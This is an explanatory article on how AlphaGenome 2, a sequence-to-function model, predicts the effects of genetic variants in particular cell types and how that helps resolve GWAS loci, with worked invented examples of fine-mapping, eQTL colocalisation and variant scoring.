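# Using AlphaGenome 2 to find the cells in which disease variants act

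## Why a genetic association does not identify the cell

AlphaGenome 2 is an AI model from Google DeepMind that predicts how a change in DNA alters the activity of genes in a chosen type of cell. Over the past twenty years, geneticists have found hundreds of thousands of associations between places in the human genome and diseases or other traits. They want predictions like AlphaGenome 2's because, for most of these associations, nobody knows what the DNA difference does or which cells it acts in.

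### What a GWAS finds

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, usually by a single DNA letter. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers determine which version each participant carries at hundreds of thousands to millions of these places. For each place, they then test whether one version is more common among people with the disease than among people without it. With so many tests, ordinary standards of evidence would produce tens of thousands of apparent hits by chance alone, so researchers require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The studies also have to be large because common variants generally have small effects, as *Polygenic Risk Scores in Dilated Cardiomyopathy* explains.

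An association study produces a list of regions, or loci. Each locus usually contains many associated variants because of how chromosomes are inherited. When the body makes eggs and sperm, it cuts and rejoins the two copies of each chromosome at a few points. A cut seldom falls between two variants that sit close together, so they are usually inherited together. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium and measure it by the correlation r between two variants across people. A variant with no effect that correlates at r = 0.9 with a causal variant will show on average about 81% (r²) of the causal variant's signal on the usual test statistic, and sampling noise can easily make it rank higher than the causal variant. One causal variant can make hundreds or thousands of its neighbours look associated, according to *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune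 diseases*.

Roughly nine in ten GWAS hits are also non-coding, meaning that they lie outside the parts of genes that encode proteins. If a variant changes a protein, a geneticist can read the change from the sequence and make at least a first guess about the mechanism. This isn't possible for non-coding variants, so the best clue is their location. Mostafavi, Spence and colleagues (2022) note in *Limited overlap of eQTLs and GWAS hits* that GWAS signals lie predominantly in DNA that is open to regulatory proteins in the cell types relevant to the trait. That suggests most of them act by changing how strongly cells use nearby genes.

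Almost every cell in the body carries the same DNA. A heart muscle cell differs from a skin cell because it uses different genes, and enhancers account for much of the difference. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that raises the activity of a gene, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of letters away. It works when proteins called transcription factors, which recognise short DNA sequences, attach to it and the DNA folds, bringing it near the start of the gene. The cell has to make the right transcription factors, and the enhancer has to be accessible, meaning that its DNA is packed loosely enough for proteins to reach. Both conditions vary by cell type.

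The set of open enhancers also varies with the cell's state. A T cell, a white blood cell that fights infection, has different enhancers open at rest than after it meets its target and becomes activated. So a variant that disrupts an attachment site might halve a gene's output in an activated T cell but have no effect in the same cell at rest or in a liver cell.

### One locus, 48 explanations

Suppose that a GWAS of an autoimmune disease turns up a locus with four variants, V1 to V4, which people nearly always inherit together. All four lie in non-coding DNA between two genes, A and B. Three types of immune cell could plausibly matter: monocytes, B cells and T cells. Suppose also that the true story, which nobody yet knows, is that V2 weakens an enhancer in T cells, so that T cells produce too little of gene A. The GWAS leaves four questions open:

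1. Which variant is causal? There are four candidates.
2. Which gene does it alter? There are two.
3. Does the risk version raise the gene's activity or lower it? A drug developer needs to know this before deciding whether to block the gene's product or boost it.
4. In which cell type or state does it act? There are three candidates, or six if each cell type can be resting or activated.

With three cell types, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 possible explanations if one variant changes one gene in one cell type. But real enhancers can serve several genes and be open in several cell types. If a variant can raise, lower or leave unchanged each gene in each cell type, there are six gene–cell pairs with three possibilities each. Excluding the pattern in which nothing changes, that gives 3⁶ − 1 = 728 patterns for each variant and 2,912 for the locus.

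The fourth question also includes whether the variant's effect in a given cell type contributes to the disease. A variant could lower the expression of gene A in monocytes, B cells and T cells, while only the change in T cells contributes to the disease. Finding a cell type in which the variant has an effect is therefore necessary, but it doesn't establish that the effect matters there.

### Fine-mapping

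Fine-mapping is a family of statistical methods for the first question. In the simplest version the analyst assumes that the locus has exactly one causal variant and that all candidates start out equally likely. For each variant i the analyst computes a Bayes factor, BFᵢ, which measures how much better the GWAS data fit the hypothesis that i has an effect than the hypothesis that no variant does. The probability that i is causal is then

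P(i) = BFᵢ / (BF₁ + BF₂ + … + BFₙ).

Say this gives V1 a probability of 0.50, V2 0.25, V3 0.20 and V4 0.05. The "95% credible set" is the smallest set of variants whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, which here is V1, V2 and V3. Excluding V4 leaves 36 of the 48 explanations. The most probable variant, V1, is not the causal one in this example.

That last outcome occurs in practice. In *Multiomic QTL mapping reveals phenotypic complexity of GWAS loci*, Arthur, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds of laboratory evidence to choose among the variants in credible sets. Lee and Mostafavi (2025) point out in a commentary, *Missing regulatory effects on complex traits*, that most of these choices differed from the ones that statistical probability alone would have favoured.

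*A catalog of GWAS fine-mapping efforts in autoimmune disease* reports that how far fine-mapping can narrow a locus depends on the size of the causal effect, the frequency of the variant, the local recombination rate, and the size and ancestry of the cohort. If two variants always occur together in the people studied, their Bayes factors are identical, and adding more participants from the same population cannot separate them. Even if fine-mapping identified the causal variant with certainty, it would not show which gene the variant affects, the direction of the effect, or the cell in which it acts.

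### eQTL mapping

To answer those three questions, geneticists have mostly relied on expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), variants associated with how much RNA a gene produces. To find them, researchers collect the same tissue from many people, measure the RNA from each gene, and test whether people with one version of a nearby variant have more of that RNA. This amounts to a GWAS with gene activity as the trait, so it has the same difficulty separating linked variants. If V2 lowers the activity of gene A, then V1, V3 and V4 will also appear to lower it.

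Researchers therefore compare whole patterns of association across a locus, a procedure called colocalisation. *Design and interpretation of eQTL-GWAS colocalisation studies* (Reales, Pullin and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that estimates the probability of five hypotheses: the locus affects neither the disease nor the gene, only the disease, only the gene, both through different causal variants, or both through the same one. A high probability for the last hypothesis makes the gene a candidate but doesn't identify the variant.

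Whether a study detects a variant's effect on a gene depends heavily on which tissue the researchers sampled. The best-known collection, GTEx, covers dozens of tissues from deceased adult donors, and most of its samples are "bulk", meaning they mix all the cells in the tissue. If T cells contribute a fifth of gene A's RNA in a blood sample, and the risk version of V2 cuts gene A's RNA by 30% in T cells only, gene A's RNA in the whole sample falls by just 6%, which a modest-sized study would probably miss.

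### Why eQTLs and GWAS loci often fail to coincide

Most GWAS hits have not yet turned up as eQTLs, although most should if they generally act by changing gene activity. In the GTEx project's analysis, 43% of GWAS hits colocalised with an eQTL, and the median across traits was 21%.

GWAS hits often fail to match known eQTLs, and one explanation is that researchers have looked in the wrong cells or at the wrong moment. Mostafavi and colleagues argued in *Nature Genetics* in 2023 for a more basic reason, that the two kinds of variant differ systematically. They compared 22,119 GWAS hits for 44 traits in the UK Biobank with 118,996 eQTLs from 38 GTEx tissues. The median GWAS hit lay 36,000 letters from the start of the nearest gene, compared with 13,000 for the median eQTL. Genes that tolerate damage poorly, as judged by how rarely people carry broken copies, made up 26% of the genes nearest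 to GWAS hits, compared with 21% for matched control variants. For eQTLs, the share was 12%, lower than the 18% for matched controls.

In their explanation, p is the frequency of a variant, β is its effect on a gene's activity, and γ is the effect of that gene's activity on the trait. The variant explains 2p(1 − p)β² of the variation in gene activity and 2p(1 − p)β²γ² of the variation in the trait. An eQTL study detects the variant if the first quantity is large enough, and a GWAS detects it if the second is.

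An example with invented numbers shows how an eQTL study and a GWAS can detect different variants. Suppose the eQTL study can detect variants that explain at least 3% of the variation in a gene's expression, and the GWAS, with far more participants, can detect variants that explain at least 0.003% of the variation in a trait. One variant explains 10% of the variation in the expression of a gene that hardly affects the trait (γ² = 0.0001). The eQTL study detects it easily, but it explains only 0.001% of the trait's variation, so the GWAS misses it. Another variant, in a distant enhancer, explains only 0.25% of the variation in the expression of a gene that affects the trait a good deal (γ² = 0.04). It explains 0.01% of the trait's variation, so the GWAS detects it, but the eQTL study doesn't.

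Natural selection widens the split between the variants found by GWAS and those found by eQTL studies. Variants that strongly disturb an important gene tend to stay rare, which reduces 2p(1 − p). A fall in p from 25% to 1% cuts it about nineteen-fold. The large γ compensates for this in a GWAS but not in an eQTL study. The eQTLs found at important genes will therefore tend to be active in cells that contribute little to the trait, so a study can identify the right gene but the wrong variant and cell. Genes for LDL cholesterol may be an example. *Missing Regulation Between Genetic Association and Transcriptional Abundance for Hypercholesterolemia Genes* examined genes whose role drugs have already confirmed in people. All of them had eQTLs in healthy tissue, but those eQTLs did not appear in the GWAS of LDL cholesterol.

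Rosen, Broadaway and colleagues (2025), in *Higher eQTL power reveals signals that boost GWAS colocalization*, attributed more of the problem to small studies. They estimated that a study of 500 donors detects about 16% of all eQTLs and a study of 5,000 about 54%, and thought both figures were probably too high. The weak eQTLs that only large studies detect are also more like GWAS hits, in that they lie farther from the start of their gene. In two large datasets, the median distance was 16,000 and 17,000 letters for the strongest tenth of eQTLs, and 43,000 and 59,000 for the weakest tenth. When the team replaced a fat-tissue study of 420 people with a combined analysis of 2,256, the number of GWAS signals that colocalised with an eQTL roughly doubled.

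Mostafavi and colleagues' model also implies that every variant that acts through gene activity becomes a detectable eQTL if the study is big enough and samples the right cells. In practice, the two positions differ over how big the study must be. By Rosen and colleagues' figures, a variant that explains 0.25% of a gene's variation, like the second one above, takes about 10,400 donors to detect with 80% probability. A study of that size is achievable for blood but hard to imagine for intestinal biopsies or developing neurons.

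The evidence is mixed on whether researchers need to sample more kinds of cell. Arthur, Nguyen and colleagues grew stem cells and early heart and pancreas cells to catch variants that act during development. eQTLs specific to those early cells accounted for only 13 of the 540 GWAS loci that the team could explain. Measuring the accessibility and chemical marking of the DNA as well as gene activity helped far more, raising the colocalisation rate 2.3-fold.

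The case for studying finer cell types is stronger in immune disease. Reales and colleagues tested 14 GWAS against 101 sets of eQTLs from blood cells and found that 34% of GWAS peaks colocalised with at least one gene. Of those peaks, 48% colocalised only in sorted or single-cell data, and 15% only in whole blood. More than half of the colocalising genes did so in only one cell type, though some of that specificity may be an artefact, since a study with few donors can miss the same effect in another cell type. Stimulated cells, which should reveal effects confined to activated states, gave no higher rate of colocalisation than resting ones. *Chromatin accessibility variation provides insights into missing regulation underlying immune-mediated diseases* also reported mixed results. Enlarging the sample for one type of immune cell line explained some additional loci, and studying other immune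 cells explained others.

### When eQTLs give too many answers

Even when a locus colocalises with an eQTL, the gene and the cell can remain uncertain. *Cell-type-resolved genetic variation shapes inflammatory bowel disease risk* reports a high rate of colocalisation, at 180 of 321 loci for the disease (56%), using eQTLs mapped in separate cell types from blood and gut. Those 180 loci implicated 419 genes, an average of more than two per locus. Reales and colleagues examined a far wider range of traits in Open Targets Genetics, a public database, and found that 47% of colocalising peaks pointed to two or more genes. The pattern persisted under a much stricter statistical threshold, which suggests that many of these genes do share an enhancer.

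A locus for multiple sclerosis on chromosome 19 resembles the invented example. In B cells, the disease signal colocalises with two neighbouring genes, *CD37* and *DKKL1*, and a map of enhancers links the same enhancer to both. *CD37* has a known role in B cell survival, while *DKKL1* is barely active in B cells and is better known from the testis. An earlier study nevertheless nominated *DKKL1*, but its protein measurements did not include *CD37*. Another study chose a third gene, *TEAD2*, from data on which pieces of DNA touch each other, but Reales and colleagues found that *TEAD2* colocalised with the disease signal only in whole blood. Just one of these genes may affect the disease, while the others merely respond to the same enhancer.

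Colocalisation with eQTLs can leave many candidate cell types. *Psoriasis risk allele function in activated Th1/17 cells* describes a search for colocalisation between psoriasis loci and eQTLs from 71 tissues, cell types and cell states. The researchers found 194 colocalising eQTLs across 69 of the 71. Psoriasis is a disease of the skin and the immune system, so in most of those 69 the variants presumably change gene expression without affecting the disease.

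### What the other methods leave open

Single-cell atlases measure gene activity in millions of individual cells, and they now cover most tissues, many stages of development and many diseases. But they rarely include enough donors to show the effects of variants, since a million cells from ten people still contain only ten genomes. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues make this point in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, and add that even the largest single-cell eQTL projects, such as TenK10K, can't cleanly separate linked variants, have little power to detect the effects of rare ones, and remain mostly confined to a few accessible tissues.

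Laboratory experiments can test V1, V2, V3 and V4 separately, even though people inherit them together. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers synthesise thousands of short DNA sequences, attach each to a reporter gene whose output they can count, and put them into cells. But outside its natural setting, a sequence lacks the packing that would close it off in some cells. It also drives the reporter gene instead of gene A or gene B, so the assay doesn't show which of the two it normally controls.

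Genome editing avoids that problem. A laboratory that changed only V2 in living T cells and then measured the expression of genes A and B would learn how much, and in which direction, V2 changes each gene's expression in that cell type. For the invented locus, this would nearly settle the question, but only if the laboratory had chosen to test V2 in T cells. The method works only in cells that tolerate editing and growth in a dish, and it covers few of the many thousands of loci that GWAS have found.

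### The release of 11 November 2026

Mostafavi and colleagues had already listed models that predict a variant's effect from the DNA sequence as one way around the biases of eQTL mapping. These models don't need donors who carry the variant. They estimate its effect by comparing predictions for the sequence with and without that one change, so the estimate doesn't include the effects of other variants that tend to be inherited with it.

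On 11 November 2026 Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome 2, a model of this kind that makes its predictions for one chosen tissue, cell type or cell state at a time. The company's announcement, *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), presents it as a way to connect single-cell biology with human genetics. In the technical paper, Gayoso and colleagues say it is meant to help annotate trait loci with their probable causal variants, the genes these variants alter, the direction of each change, and the cell states affected, which are the four questions above. In the terms of Mostafavi and colleagues' model, though, AlphaGenome 2 predicts β, the effect of a variant on a gene in a given cell. Other evidence is needed to establish γ, which is whether that gene in that cell contributes to the disease.

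According to 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers can use the model for non-commercial work through an API, and access for commercial research was limited to a small preview at launch.

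## How AlphaGenome 2 predicts an effect in one cell type

AlphaGenome 2 takes three inputs: a stretch of DNA about a million letters long, a species (human or mouse), and a condition, which can be a tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state. It predicts the results of a range of standard laboratory experiments on that DNA in those cells. To predict a variant's effect, a researcher runs the model on the DNA with and without the variant and compares the predictions.

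### From DNA letters to predicted measurements

The full input is 1,048,576 letters long, so when centred on a variant it reaches 524,288 letters in each direction. The model also accepts three shorter inputs, but according to Google DeepMind's *FAQs* the full length gives the best accuracy. One reason is that a shorter input can leave out the gene that the variant affects. An input of 131,072 letters reaches only 65,536 letters to either side of the variant, so if the variant sits in an enhancer 300,000 letters from its gene, the model cannot predict any change in that gene.

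The network is a U-Net. Its first half condenses the sequence in steps, so that each position summarises an increasingly long stretch of DNA. Its second half expands the summary back to single letters, using shortcuts that carry fine detail over from the first half. The design resembles that of AlphaGenome 1, Google DeepMind's earlier model. *Dark DNA Unveiled*, an article about AlphaGenome 1, describes a transformer between the two halves that lets distant positions influence each other. Without some such route, a change in an enhancer could not alter the prediction for a gene far away.

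The predictions cover most of the ways in which laboratories study gene regulation:

- how much RNA the cells make from each gene, and where on the DNA they start making it;
- splicing, the cutting and joining of RNA before the cell uses it;
- accessibility, or how open the DNA is;
- histone marks, which are chemical tags on the proteins that DNA winds around, some of them typical of active enhancers;
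- the attachment of particular transcription factors;
- methylation, a chemical tag on the DNA itself;
- contacts between distant pieces of DNA that folding brings together.

Some predictions have a value for every letter, and others are coarser. The model predicts histone marks and protein attachment in blocks of 128 letters, and DNA contacts in blocks of 2,048. For single-cell expression, it predicts one number per gene.

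Geneticists call one kind of measurement in one condition, laid out along the genome, a track. Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata* lists how many human tissues, cell types and cell lines supplied tracks of each kind for training the two models:

| Measurement | AlphaGenome 1 | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RNA, bulk samples | 285 | 306 |
| RNA, single cells | none | 1,943 |
| Accessibility, bulk (DNase-seq) | 305 | 330 |
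| Accessibility, bulk (ATAC-seq) | 167 | 178 |
| Accessibility, single cells | none | 704 |
| Histone marks | 219 | 221 |
| Transcription factor attachment | 163 | 181 |
| Methylation | none | 185 |
| Use of splice sites | 282 | 227 |
| DNA contacts | 12 | 73 |

Most of the new coverage comes from single-cell data. Bulk data barely grew between the two models, and the number of conditions with splicing data fell.

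### The fixed list of AlphaGenome 1

AlphaGenome 1 does not take a condition as input. For human DNA, it predicts all 5,930 tracks on its list in one pass. Naming a tissue only selects tracks from this list. In Google DeepMind's *Quick start*, a tutorial for AlphaGenome 1, asking for one type of accessibility data in the lung returns one track, and asking for RNA in the right lobe of the liver returns three. The model can't make predictions for a cell type without a track unless someone trains it further on new data.

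The design is convenient because one request covers every tissue at once. The tutorial scores a variant on chromosome 22 for 37 nearby genes in each of 667 RNA tracks, which gives 24,679 scores. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competing models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting variant effects.

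Its scores do differ between cells. Google DeepMind's *Scoring and visualizing a single variant* shows AlphaGenome 1's accessibility scores for the same chromosome 22 variant, where a negative score means that the variant closes the DNA around it. The score is −0.102 in T cells, −0.113 in CD4-positive T cells, −0.032 in natural killer cells, +0.032 in B cells and −0.009 in motor neurons. The largest effects here are in T cells, but none of these five tracks comes from the colon, and Google DeepMind chose this variant as an example because it affects gene expression there. The cell type that looks most affected depends on which cell types the reader has looked at.

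Gayoso and colleagues say that AlphaGenome 1 struggles to distinguish closely related cell types. One likely cause is its training data, since a bulk sample averages over the cells in it. Another is probably its design, since a model of this kind shares nearly all its computation across tracks and separates them only at the end.

### How a condition changes the computation

AlphaGenome 2 represents each condition as an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training to capture what distinguishes that condition. Similar cell types should have similar embeddings. The model stores embeddings for its reference conditions, which are the tissues, cell lines and cell types in its built-in catalogue. Its cell encoder can also compute an embedding from a researcher's own single-cell RNA data.

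The embedding acts through a technique called adaptive normalization. Inside a neural network, each layer produces activities, numbers that stand for patterns found so far in the DNA. A normalization layer puts them on a common scale, by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ. An adaptive one then multiplies and shifts the result by amounts computed from the condition. In its general form, for an activity h and a condition embedding c, the layer's output is

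a(c) × (h − μ)/σ + b(c).

The multiplier a and the shift b generally differ between patterns, so a condition can amplify some patterns and suppress others. Training determines how the model computes a and b from c.

In an invented example, one activity responds to the attachment site of a transcription factor made by macrophages (immune cells that engulf microbes and debris) but not by T cells. The normalised activity is 2.0 when the site is intact and 0.5 when a variant has damaged it. For macrophages, the layer might use a = 1.5 and b = 0, which gives 3.0 and 0.75. For T cells, it might use a = 1 and b = −2.5, which gives −0.5 and −2.0.

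Many networks next apply a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The macrophage values pass through unchanged, so they remain far apart. Both T cell values become zero, so later layers receive the same value for the intact and the damaged site, and the variant has no effect in T cells through this activity. A real network has many activities, and few are this easy to interpret, but the arithmetic is the same. The shift alone would cancel out when the two versions are compared, but combined with the cut-off at zero it can switch a pattern on or off.

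### Why the condition acts from the earliest layers

Before AlphaGenome 2, other groups had built models that take a condition as input. Such a model can apply the condition late, after the network has computed a summary of the DNA that is the same for every cell. The condition then determines how the network reads out that summary. AlphaGenome 2 applies the condition throughout the network, starting with the earliest layers.

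The choice between early and late conditioning matters when cells combine the same DNA signals in different ways. Suppose an enhancer contains two attachment sites, P and Q. In macrophages it works only if proteins occupy both, while in T cells either is enough. A variant that destroys P would then shut the enhancer down in macrophages and do little in T cells. A network with late conditioning has to compute both "P and Q" and "P or Q" for every such stretch of DNA, because it does this step before it receives any information about the cell. It must also compute every other rule that any of its conditions follows. If a rule matters only for telling two T cell states apart, dropping it from the summary barely increases the total training error. The network can therefore drop it, and no later step can recover it. With early conditioning, the network can apply the right rule for the cell from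 the start.

That argument is about what each design makes easy, and the experimental evidence for it is less clear. Gayoso and colleagues report that early conditioning and the larger training set together sharpened the differences between cell types, compared with models that had late conditioning or none. They also say that nobody had shown either single-cell data or conditioning to help substantially by itself. They credit the combination, so it remains unclear how much of the gain comes from where the condition enters the network.

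Comparing cells also takes more computation with early conditioning. Because the condition affects even the first layers, the model must process the DNA again for each condition. Comparing 100 conditions takes 100 separate computations for each version of the variant, whereas AlphaGenome 1 needs one. Google DeepMind still recommends the older model for a quick look across all tissues.

### What the model learned from

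AlphaGenome 1 was trained only on bulk data. The data came from large public projects such as ENCODE, GTEx and FANTOM5, according to the model card on Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models). For AlphaGenome 2, Gayoso and colleagues added 3,977 single-cell tracks of gene expression and accessibility from 36 human and mouse studies, as well as methylation data for 185 human reference conditions.

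The single-cell tracks are "pseudobulk". A single cell yields too little RNA or open DNA for a reliable profile, so the team pooled all the cells with the same label and treated the pool as one sample. A pool of 2,000 macrophages resembles a bulk sample, except that it contains only macrophages.

The original researchers labelled their cells, and those labels were matched to standard vocabularies of anatomy and cell types. A reference condition can therefore be no more specific than the original labels. If researchers labelled all their T cells "T cells", the track averages over resting and activated ones, and the model learns to predict that average. Some entries combine a tissue with a cell type, so the catalogue can hold separate versions of one cell type from different organs.

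Laboratory methods affect the data, and the model has to separate these effects from biological differences. For single-cell accessibility, it has five outputs, one for each sequencing protocol. For single-cell expression, it has separate outputs for each sequencing chemistry and for whole cells and isolated nuclei. If one study used nuclei and another used whole cells, the model can attribute part of the difference between them to the method instead of the cell type. These distinctions, along with separate counts for the two strands of DNA, also explain why Google DeepMind lists as many as 5,028 human tracks for single-cell expression.

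The model trained on the reference genomes of the two species, a single standard sequence for each, so its training data do not show how people who carry different versions of a variant differ. It can instead compare thousands of places in the genome. If DNA with a certain short sequence tends to be open in macrophages and closed in T cells, the model can learn that the sequence matters in macrophages, and predict that a variant destroying one copy will close the DNA there in those cells. The model is extrapolating from differences between places in one genome to differences between people at one place.

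### Three stages of training

In the first stage, pre-training, the team trained eight copies of the network on all the reference conditions, starting each copy from different random settings. The training data repeatedly pair the same DNA sequence with different conditions and different correct answers. The sequence can't account for those differences, so the network has to use the condition to predict them.

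In the second stage, the team froze the parts of each of the eight models that read the DNA and continued training only the condition embeddings and the layers through which they act. This training could reduce errors only by changing how conditions modify the reading of DNA, which is the part that distinguishes one cell type from another.

In the third stage, distillation, the team compressed the eight models into one. They randomly mutated DNA sequences, averaged the eight models' predictions for each mutated sequence, and trained a "student" model of the same design to reproduce the averages.

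Averaging helps because models that start from different random settings make partly different mistakes. If the eight models' mistakes were independent, the typical error of their average would be 1/√8, or about 35%, of one model's error. The true gain is smaller because all eight were trained on the same data and so share many mistakes. Distillation keeps much of the benefit of averaging without running eight models for every prediction. AlphaGenome 1 went through the same process with 64 models instead of eight, according to *Dark DNA Unveiled*.

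The mutations also train the student on the kind of input it will later have to score. Scoring a variant means comparing predictions for two sequences that differ at a single place, and the reference genome contains no such pairs. A model can predict whole tracks well and still make erratic predictions when one letter changes. No laboratory has measured what the mutated sequences do, so the student is trained on the eight models' predictions instead, and if all eight are wrong about a type of mutation, it learns the same error.

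A fourth stage then taught the model to take its condition from single-cell RNA data.

### Scoring a variant

A pair of predictions contains far too many numbers to compare by eye, so the software reduces it to variant scores. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* sets out the steps:

1. Predict the measurements for the reference version of the sequence and for the alternative version, in one condition.
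2. If the variant inserts or deletes letters, line the two predictions up again. Deleted letters get a value of zero in the alternative version, and an inserted stretch gets the highest value predicted within it.
3. Keep only the relevant positions. For expression, these are the gene's exons, the parts that remain in the finished RNA. For accessibility they are the 501 letters centred on the variant in bulk data, or 1,201 in single-cell data.
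4. Summarise each version as one number and compare the two.

For expression the comparison is a log ratio. Suppose that a variant raises the predicted expression of a gene from 40 to 60 units in macrophages and from 10 to 10.2 in T cells. On a log2 scale, where a score of 1 means a doubling and −1 a halving, the scores are

- macrophages: log₂(60/40) = 0.58
- T cells: log₂(10.2/10) = 0.03

The gene becomes 50% more active in macrophages and 2% more active in T cells. A ratio is better than a plain difference here because the gene starts from different levels in the two cells. A rise from 10 to 15 in T cells would also have scored 0.58, although it adds only 5 units instead of 20. (Google DeepMind writes the expression score with an unspecified "log" and the accessibility score with log₂. If the former is a natural logarithm, the two scores would be 0.41 and 0.02. The order of the cells is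 the same either way.)

Ratios can mislead when a gene is almost silent. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the software adds 0.001 to each expression value. If a variant raises a gene from 0.01 to 0.02 units in liver cells, the log2 score is log₂(0.021/0.011) = 0.93, well above the score in macrophages, although the liver cells hardly use the gene with or without the variant. The software therefore offers a second score, the higher of the two predicted levels, which shows whether the gene is active in that condition at all. In this example it would be 60 in macrophages and 0.02 in liver cells, so a researcher could reasonably ignore the liver result.

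Accessibility scores also use a log ratio but add 1 to each total, which reduces the problem. If the total signal around the variant rises from 99 to 199 in macrophages, the score is log₂(200/100) = 1. Where there is almost no signal, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 gives a score of only about 0.01.

The scores for expression, accessibility, histone marks, protein attachment and methylation have a sign that shows whether the alternative version raises or lowers the signal. Scores for splicing and DNA contacts give only the size of the change. The alternative version is not always the one that raises the risk of disease. When the reference version is the risky one, the researcher has to reverse the sign.

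### From scores to a claim about a cell

An expression score ties a variant to a gene and a condition, so a grid of scores can address the questions that a genome-wide association study leaves open. Take the invented autoimmune locus again, where V2 in truth weakens an enhancer of gene A in T cells. The log2 expression scores might look like this, with the signs set to show the effect of the risk version:

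| Variant | Gene A, monocytes | Gene A, B cells | Gene A, T cells | Gene B, largest in any cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| V2 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| V3 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| V4 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

V2 stands out because its score of −0.51 means that the risk version cuts gene A's expression by 30% in T cells. V1, the most probable variant according to fine-mapping, seems to have no effect. V4 appears to raise gene A's expression by about 22% in monocytes, and nothing in the table rules it out as the cause of the disease. However, fine-mapping of the association data gave V4 a probability of only 5%, compared with 25% for V2. AlphaGenome 2 doesn't use the association data, so its predictions can be combined with these probabilities without counting any evidence twice.

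The researcher can then check whether the model's other scores fit a single mechanism. If V2 weakens an enhancer, its T cell scores for accessibility and for histone marks typical of active enhancers should also be negative. The model might also predict that a transcription factor found in T cells binds less strongly at V2. A predicted fall in gene A's expression would be harder to explain if the model predicted no change at V2 itself. Agreement between these scores is weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments, because the scores all come from one network and one embedding, and a single error can affect all of them.

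Scoring four variants against 37 genes in all 1,943 human conditions with single-cell expression data gives 287,564 scores. The largest of so many will look impressive even if it is a mistake, and it will tend to overstate the true effect. A result is more believable if it also appears in related conditions, such as several kinds of T cell from different studies, or if the researcher chose a short list of plausible cell types beforehand. The scores come without a p-value or any other measure of how unusual they are, so comparing them takes some care.

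Even a clean pattern supports only the claim that V2 lowers gene A in T cells, not that this change contributes to the disease.

### Predicting measurements that nobody has made

For most cell types, laboratories have run only a few of the experiments that AlphaGenome 2 predicts. The table of training data lists human single-cell expression data for 1,943 conditions, but the three kinds of accessibility data cover 330, 178 and 704. Even if no condition had more than one kind of accessibility data, at least 731 conditions with expression data would have none.

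AlphaGenome 2 can impute the result of an assay in a condition where nobody has measured it. In AlphaGenome 1, each output belongs to one assay in one tissue, such as accessibility in the lung. In AlphaGenome 2, each output belongs only to an assay, and the condition enters separately through the embedding, so the model can combine any assay with any condition.

Suppose a rare type of macrophage has expression data but no accessibility data. Training on the expression data gives this cell type an embedding, probably close to those of other macrophages. Some of those macrophages have accessibility data, from which the model has learned how DNA and embedding together determine which stretches are open. The model then applies the same computation to the rare type's embedding to predict which of its DNA is open. This should work well if the rare type's accessibility follows from expression patterns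 it shares with other cells. It would miss an enhancer that is open in the rare type for reasons not reflected in the expression data.

Google DeepMind attaches one of three labels to each predicted track:

- **observed**: the training data included this measurement in this condition.
- **imputed_supported**: nobody supplied this measurement for this condition, but the model can infer it from another kind of measurement that the training data did include there.
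- **imputed_exploratory**: Google DeepMind has not benchmarked predictions of this kind and advises users to treat them as hypotheses.

"Observed" is the easiest label to misread. It means that the model trained on data from the cell type, such as DNA accessibility in ordinary T cells, not that anyone has measured what V2 does to T cells. The variant's effect is a prediction under all three labels, which describe only how much information about the cell type the model had from training.

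The label can also differ between tracks within one condition. In the catalogue of reference conditions, Google DeepMind marks a type of output as observed if the training data included at least one of its channels. A channel is one mark, protein or version of the assay. Transcription factors have 911 channels, but the 181 human conditions with any such data average only about nine measured tracks each (1,709 in total). So a cell type can count as observed for transcription factors even though the model has to impute about 99% of those tracks. A researcher who wants to claim that V2 blocks a particular protein in T cells needs the label for that protein's track.

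The best evidence for a disease claim is a strong expression score in a condition with observed expression, together with a consistent change in an observed accessibility track. An accessibility track labelled imputed_supported can still help explain the expression result, and the researcher can check it against an observed track from a closely related cell. If the only evidence for a cell type is an imputed_exploratory track, the prediction is just a suggestion for an experiment, because nobody knows how often such predictions are right.

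AlphaGenome 2 predicts splicing for each condition, whereas AlphaGenome 1 predicted the location of splice sites without regard to cell type. But only 227 human conditions have splicing data. For a variant that might disrupt splicing, Google DeepMind recommends combining three scores, each the largest absolute change in one type of splicing prediction, after dividing the splice-junction score by five. It also recommends using only conditions with observed splicing data or full-length RNA data. If these don't include the cell type that matters for the disease, the researcher has to rely on a related cell type that is included.

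## The test against genetic effects measured in immune cells

A prediction that a variant lowers gene A's expression in T cells is of little use unless such predictions are usually right. One way to check is to compare them, one cell type at a time, with measured expression in people who carry different versions of the variant. Google DeepMind's most prominent test of this kind used data from TenK10K, an Australian project. In its first phase, the project sequenced the genomes of 1,925 people and measured gene expression in more than five million of their blood cells.

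### How TenK10K measured genetic effects

A companion paper, *Polymorphic tandem repeats influence cell type-specific gene expression*, describes the donors, who were all of European ancestry. They were 950 people without eye disease from the Tasmanian Ophthalmic Biobank and 975 people with diagnosed or suspected heart conditions from a heart study called BioHEART. The researchers sequenced each donor's whole genome. Cheaper studies measure only a preselected set of variants and infer the rest, so they can miss the causal variant.

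The team isolated the mononuclear cells from each blood sample. These are mainly T cells, B cells, natural killer cells, monocytes and dendritic cells, and they exclude neutrophils, the most common white blood cells. The team sequenced cells from several donors together, then used software to match each cell to its donor by the genetic variants in its RNA. They also sorted the cells into 28 types by gene activity.

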